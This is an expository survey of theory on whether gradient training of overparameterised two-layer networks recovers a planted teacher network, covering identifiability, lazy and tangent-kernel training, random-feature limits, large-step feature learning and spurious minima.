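# Can gradient training of overparameterised neural networks be analysed as recovery of a planted model?

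## Training a network as recovery of a hidden one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the outputs come close to the labels in a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the loss), then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't guarantee a good result, because the loss can have many dips and gradient descent can settle in one far above the lowest. Large networks nevertheless train well in practice, and it is not obvious why.

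Much of the theory makes the problem manageable by assuming that another network generated the labels. In this teacher-student set-up, which has its roots in statistical physics, a theorist fixes one network, the teacher, and records its outputs on random inputs. A second network, the student, trains on those input-output pairs without access to the teacher's weights. The student usually has more neurons than the teacher. Can its training then be described as a search that ends by finding the teacher?

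### The two networks

An input x is a list of d numbers, each an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean zero, variance one). The teacher has one hidden layer of M neurons and computes

T(x) = Σᵢ bᵢ σ(vᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to M.

The student has K neurons and computes

S(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x), with k running from 1 to K.

Here vᵢ is the weight vector of the teacher's i-th neuron, a list of d numbers, and vᵢ · x is its dot product with the input. The activation function σ is a fixed nonlinear function of one number; a common choice is the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output weight bᵢ sets how much the neuron contributes to the total. The student's wₖ and aₖ play the same roles, and training changes only those. The squared loss is

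L = E[(S(x) − T(x))²],

where E is the average over all Gaussian inputs. To keep the formulas short, let every vᵢ have length one. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, use essentially this form, with some noise on the labels. Many papers simplify further and freeze all the output weights at one, so that only the first layer trains.

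### Why plant a teacher

With real data, nobody knows the smallest network that would fit well. If training stalls at a loss of 0.1, the optimiser may have failed, or 0.1 may be the best that any network of that size can do. A planted teacher removes this doubt. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) points out that when student and teacher share an architecture, the teacher's weights are always an optimal solution. A wider student can also copy the teacher and set its surplus output weights to zero.

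In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) train many students on the same teacher and measure success as the fraction that reach a loss below 10⁻¹⁸. That fraction depends heavily on the teacher. Among teachers with the same number of neurons, those whose neurons point in well-separated directions were the easiest to match in almost all their simulations, and those whose neurons crowd into a narrow cone were the hardest. The random Gaussian teachers that most theory papers assume fell in between. A claim that gradient descent recovers the teacher therefore needs to specify what kind of teacher it covers.

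This setup also makes the loss simpler to calculate. The quantities wₖ · x and vᵢ · x are weighted sums of Gaussian numbers, so they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which their variances and covariances determine completely. The covariance of wₖ · x and vᵢ · x is wₖ · vᵢ. Apart from the output weights, the loss therefore depends only on dot products between weight vectors. For vectors of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the overlap. A student with 4 neurons in dimension 10,000 has 40,000 first-layer weights, but against a 2-neuron teacher its loss depends on them only through 8 student-teacher dot products and 10 student-student ones.

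Goldt and colleagues proved that these few numbers are also enough to track training. When each step uses a fresh example, the products stay within order 1/√d of the solution to a fixed set of differential equations, over any fixed stretch of rescaled time. Their proof needs a bounded, smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, and a number of neurons that does not grow with d.

### Function, subspace, neurons

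"Finding the teacher" can mean at least three things. The student may compute the same function as the teacher. Its weight vectors may span the same subspace as the teacher's, where the subspace is the set of all directions one can build by combining the vectors. Or its individual neurons may line up with the teacher's. A small example distinguishes the third meaning from the first two.

Let σ(z) = z², and let the teacher's two neurons point along the first two coordinate axes, so that T(x) = x₁² + x₂². Give the student two neurons, turned by 45 degrees within the same plane:

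S(x) = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = x₁² + x₂².

The student's loss is exactly zero and its neurons span the same plane as the teacher's, but none of them matches a teacher neuron. Each has an overlap of about 0.71, in absolute value, with both teacher neurons. More data cannot help, because the two networks give the same output on every possible input. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) show in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* that for any such quadratic teacher with more than one neuron, the labels determine the teacher's neurons only up to a rotation.

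The square activation causes this ambiguity. With σ(z) = z³, the same turned pair would compute (x₁³ + 3x₁x₂²)/√2 instead of x₁³ + x₂³, so the two pairs would produce different labels. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) classifies activation functions by how fully the network's outputs determine each neuron's weight vector. Asymmetric functions determine it completely, and those with certain odd or even symmetries determine it up to a sign. ReLU-like functions leave its length undetermined, since doubling wₖ and halving aₖ doesn't change the output.

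But gradient descent can fail to find a neuron even when the labels identify it in principle. *Expand-and-Cluster* also reports that fitting a student of exactly the teacher's size usually fails to recover the teacher's parameters.

Training can also recover the subspace well before the function. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained ReLU students on a target that depends on two hidden directions, and measured how closely the directions in which the student's output varies most matched the true ones. On a scale from zero to one, the agreement for the worse-recovered direction rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, averaged over fifty random starts. The loss stayed close to its initial value during those updates.

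A student network can also get closer to the teacher's function without its neurons getting closer to the teacher's, so a falling loss alone is little evidence of recovery. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment in which a 200-neuron student trains on a 3-neuron ReLU teacher with two-dimensional inputs. When they multiply the student's output by 0.1, its weight vectors grow and gather around the three teacher directions. When they multiply it by 30, the loss falls while the weights hardly move, which is called lazy training.

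### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, call a student overparameterised when it has more neurons (K) than the teacher (M). They note that practitioners usually use the word to mean having more parameters than training examples. A student can meet either definition without meeting the other. With d = 10,000 and a teacher with 2 neurons, a student with 4 neurons has 40,004 parameters, so if it is trained on a million examples, it is overparameterised only in the first sense. A student with 2 neurons has 20,002 parameters, so if it is trained on 5,000 examples, it is overparameterised only in the second sense.

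Goldt and colleagues consider the first meaning cleaner, arguing that comparing the number of parameters with the number of samples has little justification for nonlinear functions. That seems right within the set-up, but a photograph collection has no M, so nobody can say whether an image classifier is overparameterised in the sense that most of the theorems use.

### Which loss, and how often each example is used

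The loss L above is the population loss, an average over all possible inputs, which no one can compute from data. Practitioners have only the empirical loss, the average of (S(x) − T(x))² over n training examples. With few examples, the empirical loss is rough and can have false minima that the population loss lacks. A student with more parameters than examples may drive the empirical loss to zero and still compute the wrong function. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, put the typical gap between the gradients of the two losses at about √(d/n), ignoring constants. For d = 10,000 and a million examples, that is 0.1.

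One-pass stochastic gradient descent (one-pass SGD) uses each example for only one step, so every step follows, on average, the downhill gradient of the population loss rather than the empirical loss. With small enough steps, the weights stay close to the path of gradient descent on the population loss. The number of steps equals the number of samples, so a theorist has only one quantity to track. When training reuses examples, the two numbers must be tracked separately, and the mathematics is harder because the student's weights come to depend on examples that are used again in later steps.

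Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, regard one-pass training as only an approximation for image classification, where training reuses examples many times. They consider it close to current practice for large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or twice.

### Targets with a few hidden directions

A two-layer teacher belongs to a family of models that statisticians have studied for decades. In a single-index model, the label depends on the input through one projection, y = g(v · x), where g is called the link function. In a multi-index model, the label depends on a few projections, y = g(v₁ · x, …, vᵣ · x), with r usually far smaller than d. For the teacher above, g applies σ to each projection and adds the results.

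The number of directions can be smaller than the number of neurons. For example, two ReLU neurons that point in opposite directions, v and −v, add up to |v · x|, which is a single-index model. Bruna and Hsu therefore define r as the smallest number of directions that can represent the function. Even then, the data identify only the span of the directions, because g can absorb any rotation of the directions within that span. For this reason, work on multi-index models mostly aims to recover the subspace. Recovering the individual neurons requires the further assumption that g is a sum of separate one-neuron terms, and even that is sometimes not enough, as in the quadratic example.

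### Splitting the link function into degrees

How hard a hidden direction is to find depends on the shape of g, and the standard tool for describing that shape is the family of Hermite polynomials. The first four are

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

The Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, which means that the product of any two different ones averages to zero when z is a standard Gaussian variable. The product of He₁ and He₃, for example, is z⁴ − 3z², and its average is 3 − 3 = 0. The average of Heₖ(z)² is k!, so many papers divide Heₖ by √(k!) to make the average square 1 for every k. Any reasonable link function is a sum of these polynomials.

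Take g(z) = z³. It looks purely cubic, but

z³ = 3 He₁(z) + He₃(z).

When z is a standard Gaussian input, the average of (z³)² is 15. The linear part of z³ contributes 9 and the cubic part 6, so z³ is mostly linear by this measure.

Suppose the student is a single neuron of length one with the same link as the teacher, and let m be its overlap with v. Bruna and Hsu derive the average of g(w · x) g(v · x) as a power series in m. Each degree k in the expansion contributes its share of the average of g², multiplied by mᵏ. For the cube this is 9m + 6m³, and the loss is 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³). The loss therefore depends only on m, even when the input has 10,000 dimensions. With several hidden directions, the overlaps form a matrix, and the student can get stuck with its directions in the right subspace but badly arranged within it.

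### Where a random start begins

The curve matters most near m = 0, because a random start has m very close to 0. Let w be a unit vector in a uniformly random direction. If we rotate the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis, the overlap m = w · v is the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates add up to one and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the average of m² is 1/d and the typical size of m is 1/√d.

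For d = 10,000 that is 0.01, an angle of about 89.4 degrees. The overlap is very nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01, so it exceeds 0.03 in absolute value about once in 370 draws and reaches 0.5 with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Surplus neurons hardly change this, because the best of 1,000 random neurons typically starts at an overlap of only about 0.03, and the best overlap grows more slowly than any power of the number of neurons.

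How much progress gradient descent can make from an overlap of 0.01 depends on the link function's information exponent, which is the lowest degree in the function. The table shows the power series applied to three link functions.

| Link g(z) | Loss at overlap m | Slope at m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| z³ | 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³) | −18 |
| z² | 4(1 − m²) | −0.08 |
| z³ − 3z | 12(1 − m³) | −0.0036 |

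The first and last links differ only by the linear term 3z, but at a random start the slope for the first is 5,000 times the slope for the last. The last link's slope, 0.0036, is also far below 0.1, the typical sampling error in a gradient estimated from a million examples. If the overlap is exactly zero, the last two slopes are zero, and gradient descent on the population loss would never find the hidden direction.

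Theorists call the first milestone after such a start weak recovery, meaning that the overlap stays above some fixed positive value, say 0.1, however large d becomes. Definitions vary. In *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) define weak directional recovery as a single student neuron reaching a fixed overlap with a single teacher direction, even if the student has missed every other direction. For a purely quadratic link, where individual directions are not meaningful, they instead require one student neuron to have a fixed fraction of its squared length inside the teacher's subspace. Kumar's criterion is much stricter and requires the student to recover every direction of the subspace.

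### What an answer has to contain

An analysis that treats training as recovery has to show that there is a path from overlaps of about 1/√d to whichever of the three kinds of success it claims, with no false minimum along it. It also has to give the number of samples and steps needed, and how both grow with d. Many results show that a path exists without giving these numbers. Kumar's main theorem establishes a path to the subspace, but the starting weights may have to be exponentially small, and the theorem gives no practical bound on the number of samples.

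Bruna and Hsu note that about dr/ε² examples should suffice to locate an r-dimensional subspace to within an error ε, if one could test a fine grid of all candidate subspaces. That search is infeasible, but the estimate is a natural baseline for measuring how much more data gradient descent needs.

The calculations above depend heavily on Gaussian inputs, and many theorems also assume orthogonal teacher neurons or frozen output weights. Sandbrink and colleagues observe that the weights of trained networks have a richer structure than the independent Gaussian draws of a standard teacher. A proof that a student finds a random teacher may therefore reveal little about a network learning a function with the structure of real data.

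## Wide networks that barely move: the tangent kernel and random features

In 2018 and 2019 several groups, including Simon Du and colleagues and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, proved that gradient descent drives the training loss of a wide enough network to zero. Their networks are overparameterised in the second sense, with far more parameters than training examples. The proofs do not assume a teacher and cover almost any set of labels, even random ones, where there is nothing to recover. The student's weights hardly change as it fits the training data.

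### A network close to its starting point

Collect all the student's weights in one long list θ, and let θ₀ be their values at the start. As long as θ stays near θ₀,

S(x; θ) ≈ S(x; θ₀) + ∇S(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇S(x; θ₀) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. For the two-layer student, the derivative with respect to aₖ is σ(wₖ · x), and the derivatives with respect to wₖ are aₖ σ′(wₖ · x) x. These derivatives are complicated functions of x, but they stay fixed during training, so the right-hand side is a linear model with the derivatives as features and the weights as coefficients.

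Suppose that training follows the downhill gradient of half the average squared error, in very small steps. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

dS(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (S(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇S(x) · ∇S(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave Θ its name. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and Θ measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x.

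The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but Θ normally changes as the weights do. If Θ stays at its initial value, the training dynamics are easy to solve. Let r be the vector of errors S(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the n training examples, and let Θ also stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values between them. Then dr/dt = −(1/n) Θr. The part of r along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt/n), so if all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss falls to zero exponentially fast. The labels affect only the starting value of r, so the argument works for any labels.

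Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive in the infinite-width limit when the inputs are distinct points on a sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial. With the polynomial activation σ(z) = z², by contrast, every feature is a quadratic function of x, so the linearised student cannot fit more than d(d + 1)/2 arbitrary labels, however wide it is.

Integrating the equation over all time gives the function at the end of training:

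S(x) = S₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − S₀(X)),

where S₀ is the initial output and X stands for the training inputs. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs.

### Why width keeps the kernel fixed

The student is S(x) = (1/√K) Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x), with standard Gaussian starting weights and inputs of length one. If each neuron's weights shift by a small amount δ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by roughly K · δ/√K = √K δ. A shift of about 1/√K per neuron therefore changes the output by order one. With a million neurons, each moves by about a thousandth. Θ is an average over neurons, so it changes by a similarly small amount. Jacot and colleagues proved, for smooth activations and any depth, that Θ converges to a fixed function as the layers widen and stays there during training.

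For the two-layer ReLU student one can write the limit down. If φ is the angle between two inputs of length one, then

Θ = [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ] / (2π).

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. It depends only on the angle between the inputs, so no direction in the input space counts for more than another. Before training, the kernel therefore contains no information about the teacher's directions, and training does not add any.

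The ReLU has a kink at zero, which complicates the proofs. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, describe how many proofs handle the kink. On any input, a ReLU neuron is either off, or on and linear in its weights. With a suitable learning rate and a limited number of steps, few neurons switch between the two states for any training input. One can then treat the on-off pattern as fixed at its random initial value, which makes the network linear in its first-layer weights.

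### Output scale decides whether the neurons move

Scaling up a model's output, like increasing its width, can make training lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any smooth model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number α. A weight change of size δ then changes the output by about αδ, so δ only needs to be about 1/α. The linear approximation leaves out a curvature term of about αδ², which is then also about 1/α. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over any fixed training time, both the movement of the weights and the gap between the network and its linearised version shrink in proportion to 1/α.

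The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. With a factor of 1/√K, as in the tangent-kernel analysis, training becomes lazy as K grows. With a factor of 1/K, the neurons keep moving at any width, which leads to the mean-field limit.

These factors help explain why the 200-neuron student of Simon and colleagues found the teacher's directions at an output scale of α = 0.1 but trained lazily at α = 30. The student's output is α/200 times the sum over its neurons, so α = 1 gives the 1/K factor and α ≈ 14 gives the 1/√K factor. At α = 30, about twice the value for 1/√K, tiny coordinated shifts in the weights are enough to fit the labels. At α = 0.1, the initial output is far too small to match the teacher, so the weights have to grow a great deal.

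In the original experiment, Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights instead. This has a similar effect in a two-layer ReLU network, because doubling every weight quadruples the output. They trained a student with 20 neurons on 15 points in two dimensions. Training loss fell nearly to zero with both small and large initial weights, but training recovered the teacher's directions only when the initial weights were small.

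Chizat and colleagues trained a 50-neuron student on 1,000 examples from a 3-neuron teacher in 100 dimensions, so the student was overparameterised in both senses. Its test loss rose with the size of the initial weights and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. Even with a stream of fresh training examples, the lazy student settled at a higher loss than the student with small initial weights, because a finite set of fixed features generally cannot represent the teacher exactly.

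They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with its output multiplied by ten million. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps probably overstate how much lazy training hurts accuracy, because the lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training images. The linearised problem is badly conditioned, so gradient descent solves it very slowly. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4% test accuracy.

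Real training can still be close to lazy in some cases. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models happens near the linearised regime. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode useful features.

### One neuron that random features cannot fit

A student trained lazily is a weighted sum of features that were fixed at random before training. The simplest case is the random-features model, which freezes the first layer and trains only the output weights. Such a model can fit even a linear target poorly. Yehudai and Shamir consider the target v · x, with v of length one, and a student that combines r random linear functions wₖ · x. The student can only represent directions in the r-dimensional span of its random vectors. If r is at most half the input dimension d, a large part of v almost certainly lies outside that span, and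 the squared error stays above 1/4 whatever the output weights. Gradient descent on a single linear neuron learns the same target easily.

Their main theorem makes a much stronger claim about a single ReLU neuron. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is

y = [w* · x + b*]₊,

where [z]₊ is the ReLU, w* has length d³ and the bias b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in absolute value. The student is a sum of r random features with coefficients u₁, …, uᵣ. If its average squared error is at most 1/50, then, except with exponentially small probability for moderate r,

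r · max |uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. So either the number of features or the largest coefficient must grow exponentially with the dimension.

Yehudai and Shamir prove two versions of this result. In the first, each feature starts with a random linear map of the input, which covers networks of any depth with a frozen random first layer, and there is a bias b* for which every direction of w* is hard. The second allows features drawn from any fixed distribution, including those of a linearised network, but guarantees only that some w* is hard.

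The proof uses a triangle wave, a function that zigzags between −1 and 1. One can build it by adding about 6d² ReLU neurons that share a weight vector w of norm d but have different biases. For d = 100, the projection w · x has a standard deviation of 100 and the wave has a period of 4, so it completes about 50 cycles within one standard deviation of zero. Turning w slightly shifts peaks onto troughs. As a result, any function chosen in advance has almost no correlation with the wave for a typical direction of w, and the squared correlation, averaged over directions, is exponentially small in d.

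The random features are chosen in advance. If combinations of moderately many features with moderate coefficients could approximate every ReLU neuron in the wave, the sum of those approximations would approximate the wave. But each feature is almost uncorrelated with the wave, so approximating the wave would take exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. At least one of the neurons must therefore be hard to approximate. Scaling that neuron up by d² gives the length d³ and the error of 1/50 in the theorem.

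Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the coefficients was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, confirmed this for the version with arbitrary features. They found exponentially many triangle waves, in different directions, that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. The linear combinations of r features form an r-dimensional space, which can closely approximate at most about r mutually uncorrelated functions. So r must be exponential in d, however large the coefficients are.

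Their argument also gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed. Apart from the initial output, kernel regression on n examples returns a linear combination of the n functions Θ(x, xᵢ), so learning some target neuron requires n to be exponential in d too. This holds for any kernel that does not depend on the labels. But these bounds are for squared error. Kamath and colleagues explain that proving a comparable bound on classification mistakes for an explicit family of targets would have settled a long-standing problem in circuit complexity.

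Yehudai and Shamir conclude that lazy training cannot explain even why gradient descent learns a single neuron. Their comparison is slightly uneven because the positive results they cite for single neurons usually omit the bias.

### Why low-degree polynomials are different

Yehudai and Shamir also prove that a wide two-layer network, trained by one-pass SGD from a standard random start, at some point in training does almost as well as the best polynomial of degree k with bounded coefficients. The activation must equal its power series, and that series must contain the powers the polynomial uses.

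The proof first shows that SGD with a small learning rate does nearly as well as the best moderate combination of the initial random features. The average of many random features is close to its expected value, and a suitably weighted expectation can equal any polynomial of the allowed kind. For fixed k, the width and number of steps that the theorem requires are polynomial in d, but the exponents are very large. For quadratic polynomials in 100 dimensions, the width bound contains the factor 1,200⁴⁸, or about 10¹⁴⁸. The theorem therefore shows how the required width and number of steps grow with the dimension, but it doesn't give a realistic network size.

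This is consistent with the lower bound, because the hard neuron has very large weights. A ReLU neuron with a unit-norm weight vector and no bias has an average squared output of 0.5, which the Hermite expansion splits into 0.159 at degree zero, 0.25 at degree one, 0.080 at degree two and about 0.011 at all higher degrees combined. A quadratic polynomial therefore fits this neuron with a squared error of about 0.011, which is below 1/50.

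If the weight vector has length d³ instead, the same leftover becomes 0.011 d⁶, or about 10¹⁰ for d = 100. Only polynomials of very high degree could bring that below 1/50, and the positive theorem needs exponentially many features for those.

Dividing the hard target in the lower bound by d³ gives a neuron with a weight vector of length one and an error threshold of 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. The theorem therefore rules out an almost perfect fit of an ordinary neuron with random features, but not a rough one. That is still a serious limit for a theory of recovery, because a student that finds the neuron can drive its error to zero.

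### What one large step adds

In 2022, Jimmy Ba and colleagues and, in a separate paper, Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi analysed the smallest departure from frozen features. They took a single large gradient step on the first layer, then trained only the output weights.

Suppose the student's output is close to zero at the start, so that its errors are nearly −yᵢ. A step of size η then moves neuron k to

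wₖ + η aₖ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wₖ · xᵢ) xᵢ.

The factor σ′(wₖ · xᵢ) fluctuates around an average c, which is 0.5 for the ReLU. Replacing it by c gives

wₖ + η c aₖ u, where u = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ.

Every neuron moves along the same vector u, by an amount that depends on its output weight. The change to the first-layer weight matrix therefore has rank one, since all its rows are multiples of u. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, restate the result of Ba and colleagues that the error in this rank-one approximation is negligible when K, n and d grow in proportion. The first-layer weights remain mostly random, but their shared component along u stands out clearly from the noise.

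Whether u points towards the teacher depends on the link function g. For a single-index target y = g(v · x), the average of yx is v times the average slope of g, which is also the coefficient of He₁ in g. For g(z) = z³ that coefficient is 3, and with n examples u is about 3v plus noise of length √(15d/n). With 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the overlap between u and v is about 0.61, compared with 0.01 for a random vector. For g(z) = z³ − 3z the coefficient is zero and u is pure noise. This kind of step finds the direction only when the information exponent is one.

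Frozen features do much worse at this sample size. Moniri and Hassani note that a random-features student can learn only the linear part of the target when K, n and d grow in proportion. After the step, the output weights can also use nonlinear functions of u · x.

Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) prove in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* that the random-features kernel after the step is approximately the original kernel applied to inputs stretched along v. So the student still acts like a kernel method, but its kernel now depends differently on the teacher's direction than on all the others. Over the range of step sizes they analyse, the square of the stretch grows from a constant to almost order d. Their proof requires a bounded link function with information exponent one.

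A rank-one update cannot separate several teacher neurons. If the teacher has two perpendicular neurons with equal linear parts, u points halfway between them, so its overlap with each is at most 0.71. The update therefore does not recover the subspace the neurons span, which would require both directions.

Damian and colleagues obtained more directions by subtracting the linear part of the labels before the step. The quadratic part then drives the update and moves different neurons in different directions inside the teacher's subspace. They proved that about d² samples are enough to learn a polynomial of fixed degree p that depends on a few directions, provided its quadratic part involves all of them. A kernel method may need on the order of dᵖ samples.

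### One step compared with two

Moniri and Hassani worked out what a second step on the first layer adds when K, n and d stay in proportion. If the step sizes are K^p and K^q, with p and q both below 1/2, the second step adds q/(1/2 − p) new directions, rounded down to a whole number and capped by the degree of the activation function. For example, it adds two when p = 0.3 and q = 0.4. If p + q is below 1/2, it adds none, and two steps on the same examples have the same effect as one longer step.

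The new directions have the form

uⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (u · xᵢ)ʲ xᵢ, with j = 1, 2, and so on.

Here u comes from the first step, so u · xᵢ is that step's linear prediction for example i. What these directions contain depends on whether the two steps use the same examples.

If the second step reuses the first step's examples, u already includes a contribution from example i, so u · xᵢ contains the term yᵢ |xᵢ|²/n, which is about (d/n) yᵢ. The direction u₂ therefore includes an average of yᵢ³ xᵢ. For the target z³ − 3z, the average of zy is zero but the average of zy³ is 324, so the dot product of u₂ with v tends to 324(d/n)². The second step finds a direction that the first could not, even though the information exponent is three.

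With fresh examples, u · xᵢ has no such term. Moniri and Hassani prove that the new directions then have a vanishing dot product with any teacher direction that lacks a linear part. They checked both cases for the target z³ − 3z with 40,000 examples in 14,000 dimensions, using a student with 20,000 neurons and step sizes of K^0.3 and K^0.4. One of the leading directions of the first-layer weights aligned with v when the second step reused the examples, but none did when it used fresh ones.

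## The loss landscape: do extra neurons remove false minima?

Lazy training never recovers the teacher's neurons, because the student's neurons hardly move. Even when they do move, training can get stuck at a spurious local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss but the loss is still above its global minimum. Theorists usually look for such minima in the population loss, then ask whether they remain when the student has more neurons than the teacher (K > M).

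ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs suit this question because their loss has an exact formula. If θ is the angle between w and v, then

E[σ(w · x) σ(v · x)] = |w| |v| [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π).

Expanding the square in L gives a sum of such terms, one for each pair of neurons, so one can calculate the loss, its slope and its curvature at any point without sampling data. In the best-studied case, there are no biases, all output weights are fixed at one, and the teacher's neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length one.

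### What zero loss implies

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) describes every global minimum in this case. At each one, every student neuron is a non-negative multiple of a teacher neuron, and the multipliers for each teacher neuron sum to one.

This follows from the kinks of the ReLU. A neuron has a kink wherever w · x = 0, and since all output weights are positive, kinks can add up but never cancel. A student that computes the teacher's function must therefore have its kinks exactly where the teacher does, so each of its neurons points in the same direction as a teacher neuron or in the opposite direction. Because [−z]₊ = [z]₊ − z, a neuron that points in the opposite direction adds an extra linear term, and the extra terms from perpendicular teacher neurons cannot cancel each other. So for these teachers, recovering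 the function means recovering the neurons, which is not true for quadratic activations.

When K = M, the global minima are the M! ways of assigning student neurons to teacher neurons, and they are isolated points. Now add one surplus neuron to a student of a two-neuron teacher. The weights

w₁ = v₁, w₂ = αv₂, w₃ = (1 − α)v₂

give zero loss for every α between 0 and 1, so the minima form a line segment. At α = 0 the second neuron has length zero, and it can start to take over part of v₁ instead. The segments therefore join up into one connected set. This flatness also affects how fast training converges near a minimum.

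### Spurious minima for perpendicular teachers

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist for K = M from 6 to 20. They also found such minima when the student had one more neuron than the teacher, for teachers with 8 neurons and with 10 to 19.

They first ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with positive loss. The computer then bounded three quantities: the length of the gradient there (at most ε), the smallest curvature in any direction (at least λ) and the third derivatives nearby (at most B). A move of length t changes the loss by at least

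−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some distance r in every direction. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. The loss cannot fall to zero within so small a sphere, so the minimum is spurious. Safran and Shamir used arithmetic of guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors. The result also holds for any input dimension above M and, in high dimensions, for nearly all random Gaussian teachers, whose neurons are almost perpendicular.

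In the six-neuron example, five student neurons each have an overlap of about 0.95 with a different teacher neuron. The sixth has an overlap of −0.77 with the remaining teacher neuron, so it points largely the wrong way. The other five lean slightly towards that teacher neuron, which compensates for the error. The student predicts well, with an average squared error of about 0.05, or 2.5% of the variance of the labels, even though it has not recovered one of the teacher neurons at all.

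Safran and Shamir also counted how often gradient descent ended at a spurious minimum, in 1,000 runs from random starts for each pair of sizes:

| Teacher neurons (M) | K = M | K = M + 1 | K = M + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

In students of up to 20 neurons, no run got stuck when there were two or more surplus neurons. With only one, the failure rate rises steeply with teacher size, reaching 49.1% for a 19-neuron teacher, so more than two surplus neurons may well be needed for larger teachers.

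Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain part of this pattern. They group minima into families by symmetry and follow each family as the teacher grows. One family has the symmetry of the six-neuron example, with one student neuron singled out and the rest alike. It exists from M = 6 without surplus neurons and from M = 8 with one, and it disappears with two. Six and eight are also the smallest sizes at which Safran and Shamir found spurious minima in these two cases.

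Adding just one extra neuron turns a more symmetric family of false minima into saddles, points from which some direction leads downhill. For large teachers, the downhill curvature is only about −0.0075, while the steepest upward curvature grows like M/4. Gradient descent can leave such a saddle, but probably slowly.

### How splitting a neuron opens a way out

Take a spurious minimum and replace one neuron w by two neurons, αw and (1 − α)w. The student computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, but it can now move in a new way. Tilt the two parts in opposite directions, to

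αw + εu and (1 − α)w − εu,

where u is perpendicular to w. The two vectors still add up to w, so the output changes only for inputs close to the kink at w · x = 0. There it can only rise, because [p]₊ + [q]₊ is never less than [p + q]₊. To leading order the loss changes by

ε² Q(u) / (α(1 − α)),

where Q(u) is, up to a positive constant, the average of (S(x) − T(x))(u · x)² over inputs on the kink.

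If the student's output there is too low on this weighted average, Q(u) is negative, so the tilt lowers the loss and the old minimum becomes a saddle. If Q(u) is positive for every u, every tilt raises the loss. A global minimum has S = T everywhere, so splitting never turns it into a saddle.

Safran and colleagues proved that every spurious minimum with K ≤ M has at least one neuron with a negative Q(u), provided that the lengths of the student's neurons sum to at most M. They could not prove that all spurious minima meet this condition; their general bound on the sum is K times M. So they tested it for every K = M from 6 to 100, with 500 ordinary random starts each and another 100 from very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, usually with a sum slightly below M (5.98 in the six-neuron example). At each of these minima, splitting any neuron produced a saddle.

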